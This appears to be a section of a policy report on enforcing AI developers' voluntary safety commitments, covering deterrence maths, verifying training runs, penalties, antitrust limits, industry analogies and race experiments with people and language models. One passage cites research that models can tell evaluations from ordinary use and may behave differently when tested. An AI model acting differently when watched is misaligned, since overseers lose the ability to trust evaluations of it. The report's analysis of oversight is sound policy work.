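Suppose an institution takes t rounds to discover a breach and then cuts the cheater's speed by s_β. The cheater moves s steps a round until then and s − s_β steps afterwards, while its honest partner moves one step a round throughout. The cheater loses the race only if the institution discovers the breach before round

t = W(1 + s_β − s)/s_β.

In the usual race of 100 steps, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a penalty of 1, the deadline for punishment is round 50. If the honest partner has to impose the penalty and loses 0.3 of its own speed by doing so, the deadline is about round 36. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to work in any round, because it only slows the cheater to its partner's speed, and the cheater keeps its lead.

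Some breaches go undetected. At a risk of 0.6, keeping the commitment yields an average payoff of 51 a round. A cheater averages about 61 against a careful partner that never finds out and about 2 against one that punishes it from the start, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 17 per cent. At a risk of 0.35, near the bottom of the dilemma zone, an undetected cheater averages 99, so the chance of punishment has to be about 50 per cent to deter cheating.

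The model therefore still works if detection is fairly slow or uncertain, as long as the penalty takes the prize away from the cheater, but few real penalties are large enough to do that.

### The deterrence condition

A developer that cares only about its expected profit will keep a promise if

q × L > G,

where q is the probability that somebody detects and punishes a breach, L is what the punishment costs the developer, and G is what it gains by cheating.

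To use invented numbers, if cheating is worth $10 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. At a 10 per cent chance, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. A developer can't lose more than it has, so beyond some point only better detection helps.

Mistakes make this harder. If an honest developer faces a probability f of punishment for something it didn't do, the condition becomes

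(q − f) × L > G,

because honesty no longer guarantees safety from the penalty. With the same $10 billion gain, a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheater and a 10 per cent chance of punishing an honest signatory, the penalty has to exceed $25 billion. An honest signatory should then expect to lose $2.5 billion through false accusations, which is a good reason not to sign. If inspectors could catch 90 per cent of cheaters with the same error rate, a penalty of $12.5 billion would be enough, and the expected loss from false accusations would fall by half.

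In Gan's scenario, a lab that secretly raised its research share would expect about 1.7 times what it would get by keeping its commitment. Even a penalty that took everything the lab had won would not deter it if the chance of punishment were below about 41 per cent.

### What outsiders can check

The critic in Homeland Security News Wire, who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, writes that the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. How well an AI commitment could meet that test depends mostly on what the developer promises.

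Promises about large training runs are probably the easiest to verify, because such runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify them in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give a record of the run to inspectors, who would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also track who owned the chips.

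They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer hides a run on a share m of its chips and inspectors check k chips at random, the probability that they find it is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

If a training run uses 1 per cent of the chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, since sampling in one data centre can't reveal another. Inspectors can also use the checks to establish how much training took place, which helps them verify a promise about pace but is much less useful for verifying a promise to be careful.

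Internal use is harder to see because a company can have an unreleased model write code or design its successor without anyone outside noticing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows why such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An evaluator could check compliance against records of who used the model and when, but without access to those records would have to trust the company.

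An outsider can easily confirm that a safety test took place but may struggle to tell whether it was any good. Models can also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use, and Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that leading models could often tell the two apart (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025).

The outside evaluators working in 2026 could detect some breaches. METR has continuing access at Anthropic, which gives it a reasonable chance of noticing a change in how the company trains or uses its models. Transluce and Apollo Research have only weeks or months at OpenAI, so they would miss a breach that began after they left. None of the evaluators has the power to rule that a company has broken a commitment, and they have no shared written commitments to judge companies against.

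Even a striking finding doesn't establish a breach unless a written commitment states what was promised and how to measure it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, but the company had never promised a particular speed or agreed on how to measure it.

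Employees often know more than visiting inspectors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission encourages whistleblowers by paying them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. An AI agreement could do the same, though rewards of that size would also attract some false reports.

Another possibility is to make the developer prove that it was careful. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine company can't collect its prize until it shows the authorities that its vaccine is safe and that it followed the procedures. The authorities don't have to catch cheaters, because a company without this evidence can't sell its vaccine. A licence to release AI models could work the same way, but it wouldn't stop a company from using an unlicensed model internally.

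### Penalties and what they cost the punisher

Once someone has found a breach, someone has to be willing to punish it. The table lists the main options.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What it costs the punisher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | Evaluators, employees or rivals | Lost access, a lost job or a libel suit | Works only if customers, staff or investors care |
| **Expulsion** | The other signatories | One less developer bound to be careful | The cheater can now race openly |
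| **Loss of shared information** | The other signatories | The cheater's information in return | May make the cheater's models more dangerous |
| **Loss of computing power** | Chip makers and cloud companies | Lost sales | Suppliers may profit from the cheater's success |
| **Damages** | A court or arbitrator, after somebody sues | Legal fees and perhaps years of delay | Courts may refuse to award more than the loss |
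| **Forfeited deposit** | Whoever holds the money | Almost nothing | Ties up money for as long as the agreement lasts |

Han and colleagues suggest that one effective way for developers to punish a cheater is to damage its public reputation. Publicity is quick and needs no contract, but a company can refuse to invite back the evaluators best placed to expose it.

Expulsion alone is a weak threat. It puts a cheater in the same position as a developer that never signed, which owes no penalty in the race model, and a developer that has already built a lead might be glad to leave. Cutting it off from shared information strengthens the threat, but not if the information is about security flaws or dangerous behaviour, because withholding that also makes the other signatories less safe.

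Losing computing power is the sanction closest to the speed penalties in the race model. If progress depended only on computing power, suppliers would have to take away two-thirds of a cheater's supply to slow it from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. They may not want to, because some cloud companies partly own the developers they would be punishing. aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

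If courts detect a breach of contract half the time, damages have to be at least twice what the cheater gained to deter it. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, because they regard it as a penalty. English courts have been more flexible since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), which allows a heavier payment if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. Developers that want a serious financial penalty might therefore do better to sign under English law.

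Developers could also agree in advance to arbitration, in which people they choose, possibly including engineers, decide the dispute instead of a court. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which commits them to enforcing foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. Expecting ordinary contracts to bind developers in different countries is therefore more realistic than it first seems.

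Arbitration can take years, but some arbitration rules provide for emergencies. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should normally issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. An order to stop a training run at that point would do far more good than damages awarded after the AI race is over. But arbitration is usually confidential, so a company that loses may avoid bad publicity.

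A deposit avoids having to collect money from a company that won't pay. Each developer pays a neutral body when it signs and gets the money back if it keeps its commitment. The neutral body still has to decide whether there was a breach, and a court might treat a very large deposit, too, as an unenforceable penalty.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal for binding an AI developer by contract concerns profits rather than safety. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. A company would sign while it still thought such profits unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. In return, it could expect goodwill from the public, its staff and governments.

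The obligation depends on the company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the portion between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe about $209 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profits.

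A breach of this promise would be easier to detect than a breach of a safety promise, because large companies already publish audited accounts. Enforcing the promise against a company that has become immensely rich would be harder. The company could move profits to a related business or to another country, so the contract has to define the company broadly and name someone with the right to sue.

Han and colleagues argue that the clause needs significant new legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts can enforce the safety commitments they propose. That contrast seems overstated. Both rest on contracts, and establishing whether a company trained a model safely takes more new infrastructure than adding up its profits.

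In the race model, the clause would make almost no difference to how careful developers are. A levy that takes the same share of the prize from careful and careless winners doesn't move the boundaries of the dilemma zone, because the size of the prize cancels out. In Gan's model, the levy helps a little, because half of what the labs have at stake doesn't depend on who wins. If the levy took half of the prize, a racing lab would accept a month's delay that removed at least about 5.8 per cent of the danger, compared with 8.3 per cent without the levy.

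The design would be more useful as a penalty. Developers could each promise to hand over half of their later profits above some level if they broke the safety agreement. The penalty would grow with those profits, and the developer could pay it out of them. By Gan's figures, a penalty of half would deter the large secret breach described above if the chance of detection were over about 80 per cent.

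### Groups that chose their own penalties

Experiments suggest that people keep promises better when they face penalties for breaking them, and better still when they chose the penalties themselves. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). People in groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid everyone less when the group overused it. In some versions they could talk once, pay a fee to fine another member, or both.

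The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain the groups achieved from the shared resource when each person had 25 tokens a round.

| | Before the cost of fines | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| **No discussion or fines** | 21% | 21% |
| **Fines but no discussion** | 37% | 9% |
| **One discussion but no fines** | 55% | 55% |
| **One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters** | 85% | 67% |
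| **One discussion, with fines chosen by the group** | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, fines left people worse off than having no fines. Members spent so much on punishing each other that they lost more than they gained from using the resource carefully, and some fines were simply revenge. Groups that discussed a plan and adopted their own fines rarely needed to use them. Their members broke the agreement in about 4 per cent of decisions, compared with 42 per cent in groups that could have adopted fines but didn't.

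That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the fines, because the groups chose whether to have them, and groups that accept penalties may contain more people who intend to keep their word. Only a handful of groups faced the choice. But the difference between 67 and 90 per cent still suggests that AI developers should help to write the penalties, as they would under a voluntary binding commitment.

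Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013). To deter cheating, a deposit has to exceed what a signer expects to gain by it. In the fund described earlier, where each payment of 10 returns 5 to the person who made it, someone who signs and keeps the money gains 5, so the deposit must be above 5. If the organizers caught only half of the cheaters, the deposit would have to exceed 10, which is more than the payment it secures.

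Both experiments made detection easy. Participants in the 1992 study could see what each member had invested, and an experimenter who holds deposits knows who has paid. The experiments are good evidence that penalties can work once a breach is visible, but making breaches visible is the part AI developers find hardest to arrange.

### When punishing a rival is illegal

Competition law may stop developers from using some of these penalties, or from making the agreement at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements, such as those between rivals to limit output, without hearing the justification.

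A binding pause could fall into that category, as Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market.

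The legal risk depends on how binding the agreement is. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If the developers sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. It is lower if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though one developer's failed test would still stop the others' work on similar models.

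This conflicts with Han and colleagues' proposal. Monitoring and penalties make a commitment credible, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that the rivals had an agreement.

Competitors that punish a cheater by jointly refusing to deal with it may be running an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something its members needed to compete. Losing access to chips would be a much harsher penalty than losing a discount on stationery, and therefore harder to defend.

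Developers can face a lawsuit without signing anything. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal pact through public statements on 12 September and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses.

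Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let slower releases follow.

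Safety standards can also hide a cartel. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak test and promise not to do more than it requires.

### The state of an exemption

In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies discuss safety, but OpenAI said it didn't need one for that. By early December, Congress hadn't passed any exemption for agreements to slow AI development.

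The most relevant proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if their only real purpose was to reduce certain security risks, including loss of human control and AI help with biological weapons. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict.

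If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase overall risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The public wouldn't see the companies' notices.

The bill would remove much of the legal risk from a joint pause, but it doesn't mention penalties for breaking one. Its information-sharing provision states that it doesn't permit boycotts. Signatories could therefore agree to slow down under the bill and still face a lawsuit if they jointly boycotted a signatory that broke the agreement.

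Federal officials have been cool towards an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward suggested that current law allows some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity supports exchanging technical information about threats, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development.

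Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so their answers are a rough guide to opinion. One expert warned that industries have a long history of presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. According to Lent and Schwartz's *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026), the department revived these letters in July 2026 and the following month withdrew one issued in 1987. A letter also doesn't stop customers from suing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection.

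Felstead argues that a statute ordering every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Amodei had moved in that direction by the end of November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Such a law would apply to every developer, however, so it would not be a voluntary commitment.

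### Inspections in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators have run one of the most successful systems of mutual inspection. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and rate it.

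INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face his peers. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the executives cared because another serious accident at any plant could have destroyed public support for all of them. Federal law also makes every operator help pay for a major accident at another operator's plant.

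INPO can't fine anyone, so its influence depends on others. An insurer that the operators own requires them to belong to INPO and considers its evaluations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much that last power mattered. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money. INPO sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

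The plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the early 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

### Contracts in the clothing industry

The Bangladesh Accord used contracts instead of a regulator. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands began to sign the Accord, a five-year agreement with two international union federations, and about 200 eventually joined. Engineers independent of the brands inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings.

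The brands promised to help ensure that factories could afford repairs and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A factory that lost all of these customers could hardly stay in business. A brand could usually find another supplier, so it lost little by punishing a factory.

The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its own promises. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both a little over a year later. In one, a brand whose name stayed confidential agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

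By the time the agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than 80 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. It's hard to say how much the threat of arbitration contributed, because a separate programme of mainly North American companies, which gave unions no comparable right to enforce it, also reported that its factories had completed most of their repairs.

### What AI developers have and lack

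The table sets out what the two schemes relied on and whether AI developers had something similar at the end of 2026.

| What the scheme relied on | Nuclear operators | Clothing brands | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular access for inspectors** | Yes | Yes | At Anthropic, and more narrowly at OpenAI |
| **Agreed standards** | Yes | Yes, for fire and building safety | Few, and companies interpret them differently |
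| **An authority that can stop work** | The regulator | Inspectors could call for an evacuation | The EU can restrict sales, but the US has no equivalent |
| **Pressure from insurers or customers** | A shared insurer | Brands that could stop buying | Possible through chip and cloud suppliers |
| **An outsider that can enforce the promise** | The regulator | The unions | No union or auditor with a contractual right to sue |
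| **Little to gain by being first** | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row may be the most important. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so one plant lost little by helping another run safely. Clothing brands competed for customers, but a safer factory didn't decide which brand would dominate the industry. An AI developer could lose the race by sharing its methods with a rival's inspector, which is a strong reason to use evaluators who don't work for any of the competing developers.

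AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident will hurt them all. The attack on Hugging Face led to investigations of several companies, including some that were not involved. But an AI developer may hope to win before the public reacts, whereas nuclear operators couldn't escape a collapse in public trust by generating electricity faster.

The Bangladesh Accord offers the better model for the contract. Each AI developer could sign separately with an independent body, leave a deposit and accept arbitration if the body's evaluators found a breach. The body would need enough money to bring a case against one of the world's richest companies, and the right to publish the result so that a developer couldn't pay for a breach and keep it secret.

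## Who bears the risk, and does regulation hold back useful work?

A contract with an independent body might hold developers to what they signed, but they would sign only if it benefited them. Han and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because developers in the low-risk zone can refuse and keep taking worthwhile risks. But their view assumes that the developers who take a risk also bear the loss. If a disaster would hurt other people too, developers may refuse to sign even when everyone else would want them to be careful.

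### Adding harm to outsiders

The race model leaves out those other people, but its payoffs make them easy to add. The calculation here extends the model and doesn't appear in Han and colleagues' papers.

Suppose that when a developer's UNSAFE race ends in disaster, people outside the race lose h, averaged over the rounds like the other payoffs. After subtracting the outsiders' expected loss, each of two UNSAFE developers contributes

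77 × (1 − p_r) − h × p_r,

while each of two SAFE developers still contributes 51. Skipping safety is better for developers and outsiders together only if the first figure exceeds 51, which means that p_r must be below 26/(77 + h).

With no harm to outsiders, the boundary is 0.34, as before. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does (h = 77), the boundary halves to 0.17. At h = 100 it is 0.15, and at h = 1,000 it is about 0.02. The table uses h = 100.

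| Risk of disaster | Each UNSAFE developer's payoff | The same, minus harm to outsiders | Each SAFE developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 69 | 59 | 51 |
| **0.15** | 65 | 50 | 51 |
| **0.25** | 58 | 33 | 51 |
| **0.34** | 51 | 17 | 51 |
| **0.60** | 31 | −29 | 51 |

At a risk of 0.25, each developer gains about 7 by skipping safety, and outsiders lose 25 for every developer that does so. Developers don't bear this loss, so it doesn't change their decision about signing, and they still do better by committing only when the risk is above 0.34. Between 0.15 and 0.34, developers prefer to take the risk even though society would rather they didn't, and a penalty for breaking commitments is useless because no developer has committed. A common rule in this range would count as over-regulation by the paper's definition, but it would be the right policy.

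Outsiders also benefit from AI and may want it soon. Suppose each SAFE developer gives its customers an extra benefit of 100 a round, and each UNSAFE one gives 150 because it finishes sooner, unless a disaster destroys that benefit too. With the same harm of 100, the boundary rises from 0.15 to 0.23. Larger benefits raise it further, but never above 0.34. Counting customers' gains therefore narrows the range in which developers take too much risk but doesn't eliminate it.

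### When disaster strikes the other developer

Han and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that a disaster may affect society as a whole. But the supplement they cite for details extends the loss only to a SAFE developer racing against an UNSAFE one, and the SAFE developer has almost nothing to lose in a short race.

In a long race, shared losses make developers less careful, because careful developers lose earnings to disasters they didn't cause. Copying a rival's last move beats UNSAFE only above a certain risk of disaster. That threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33 if a careful rival loses half its earnings, and to 0.5 if it loses all of them. The supplement treats the extra risk-taking as an improvement because it raises the developers' average earnings, but counting harm to the public could easily reverse that judgement.

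In this variant, two UNSAFE developers also can't ruin each other. If a disaster at either one ruined both, and the two disasters were independent, each would keep its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². The risk above which the pair does better by playing SAFE would then fall from 0.34 to 0.19. The boundary for signing would also fall to 0.19, because a developer that refuses to sign ends up in an UNSAFE race where a disaster at its rival can ruin it.

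Voluntary commitments can therefore deal with a danger that developers share, as in Gan's model, but harm to outsiders needs another remedy.

### Making developers count the harm

One solution is to make any developer that causes a disaster compensate outsiders in full. Its payoff from skipping safety would then fall by the harm it caused, and signing would become worthwhile at a risk of 0.15 or higher.

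But in the model, the developer has nothing left to pay with after a disaster, because the disaster has already taken everything it earned. The legal economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) how people who can't pay for the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would help, because the developer would pay before the disaster. At a risk of 0.25 and a harm of 100, a fair premium for an UNSAFE developer would be 25 a round, which would reduce its payoff from 58 to 33. But the insurer would have to know the risk, which regulators had trouble determining.

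A government could instead reward developers that sign and keep their promises. With h = 100, a reward of about 15 a round would lower the boundary for signing from 0.34 to 0.15. In general the reward has to be 26h/(77 + h), which depends on how bad a disaster would be but not on how likely it is. The government therefore still doesn't need to know which zone the developers are in, which is the main attraction of voluntary commitments. But 15 a round is 15 per cent of the prize, and the government would have to pay it to each developer.

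Customers can protect themselves to some extent. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers that choose between safe and unsafe products and users who can check up on them at a cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 4 in each round that users use its product, safety costs it 1, the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5, and there are ten rounds. If users trust it blindly, it earns 3 a round by being safe and 3.5 by being unsafe. If they check and leave after one unsafe round, it averages only 0.35 a round by being unsafe.

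Once most products are safe, however, users can save money by no longer checking, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that AI stays safe and widely used when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Bystanders are worse off than users because they can't respond to an unsafe product by cancelling a subscription.

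### How people play the race

The zones also depend on an assumption about how developers respond to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people recruited online to play a version of the race.

Each participant ran a company competing against one other company, with the same speeds and payoffs per round as in the original model. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

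The winner then risked losing all its earnings from the race to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent that both players knew from the start. Losers faced no such risk, however often they had played UNSAFE.

Because the prize came at the end of the game however fast anyone moved, speed was worth less than in the original model. Two players who always played SAFE could expect 59 points each, while two who always played UNSAFE could expect 68 × (1 − p_r) each, so the pair did better with SAFE when the risk was above about 0.13. By the risk-dominance test, always playing SAFE beat always playing UNSAFE when the risk was above about 0.66. One of the three risk levels was below both thresholds, one was between them, and one was above both.

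*Humans Are More Diverse* gives the predictions of the experiment's evolutionary model, which also includes players who copy their rival's last move. The table compares what participants did from the second round on with the model's predictions for a population that strongly favours successful strategies.

| Maximum risk | Zone | Predicted UNSAFE choices | Participants' UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|---|---|
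| **10%** | Low-risk | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| **60%** | Dilemma | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| **90%** | High-risk | 1.9% | 56.4% |

People responded to risk much less than the theory predicts. Domingos and Han compared the two higher risk levels, as planned, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent level after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected. Risk-taking was higher at that level, but only by about 8 percentage points.

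The most worrying result is at the highest risk level, where participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. In the race model, fear of disaster is enough to keep developers careful at this level. If companies behaved at all like the participants, the high-risk zone would need intervention more urgently than the dilemma zone. In the dilemma zone, however, participants chose SAFE over 40 per cent of the time without any agreement or penalty, so competition alone didn't produce the near-universal recklessness that the model predicted.

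There are good reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts. The prize was £2, nobody else could get hurt, and a player who expected to lose had nothing to lose by being reckless. Each participant also played only one race, whereas the theory describes how a population ends up behaving after many rounds of imitation. However, AI companies may not get many races to learn from either.

The evolutionary model fitted the data best when players' success had little influence on whether others copied them. At the best-fitting setting, a player has about a 52 per cent chance of copying someone who is 10 points ahead. In the main simulations of voluntary commitments, the chance is above 99.99 per cent, and the weakest influence that Han and colleagues tried in that work was ten times as strong as the best fit. Commitments would presumably make less difference at the best-fitting setting, because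 payoffs would barely affect who signs.

Participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race, didn't predict how often they played UNSAFE. The measure was their choice among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players played SAFE, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing UNSAFE by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just played UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, a lead seemed to increase the odds of playing UNSAFE again. The rival's last move predicted UNSAFE play much more reliably than the size of the lead did.

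### How language models play it

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 of these human players with seven language models that each played the same game 60 times. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

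GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but it often played differently from people. Grouping the plays by their sequence of moves and positions revealed eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's plays followed just three of them and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. Claude Opus 5 was closest to the theory at the two extremes, since it chose UNSAFE almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

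Adding competitors had no consistent effect, although the race model predicts that larger groups will be more reckless. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

Language models may not understand the game well. The researchers gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Telling a model its company executive's attitude to risk could also greatly change how it played. Among the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description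 to the boldest raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

These results are limited evidence of how companies would behave, but they illustrate a weakness in assuming that everyone responds to the same payoffs in the same way. If real developers differ as much as these players do, how dangerous a race becomes will depend on who is in it as well as on the risk and the prize.

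Neither study let players sign an agreement, and neither put a third party's money at stake. A direct test of voluntary commitments would do both, for example by letting players decide before the race whether to sign and by taking part of a bystander's pay after each disaster.

### What rules have cost in other industries

Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for regulation, but rules can still stop useful work. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen measured this in France, where many labour regulations apply once a company has 50 employees (*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, 2023). A company with 49 employees that invents something successful may have to grow past the threshold, so the rules act as a tax on its success.

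Companies just below the threshold were less likely to file patents, and they responded less to new demand for their products. The economists estimate that the regulations reduce innovation in the French economy by 5 to 6 per cent. The loss was in small improvements, and the rules did not seem to reduce radical inventions. That is mildly reassuring for AI, although many useful AI products are small improvements.

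The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, seems to have affected its market more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps and found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the law took effect, young European technology companies raised less money in fewer deals than American ones.

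These studies measure the losses from the rules but not the benefits. People may have been better off without some of the apps that vanished, and investors may have avoided companies whose business depended on misusing data. Still, a third of apps is a large share to lose, and a regulator can't know in advance which of them would have become valuable.

### When rules help

Rules can also direct innovation towards the problem they address. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patenting. A rule that made unsafe AI expensive might similarly lead developers to invent cheaper precautions. In the race model, precautions that slow developers less shrink the low-risk zone, so a rule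 would suppress useful risk-taking in fewer cases.

Clear rules can be better for innovators than vague ones. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited about seven months longer for approval than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, but approvals became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. An AI developer that doesn't know what an adequate safety test looks like could face the same kind of delay.

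There is little direct evidence on the effects of AI rules. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. Using data on more than 8,000 programmers, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban disrupted people's work, but its overall effect is unclear, and the evidence is about losing access to AI rather than making AI safer.

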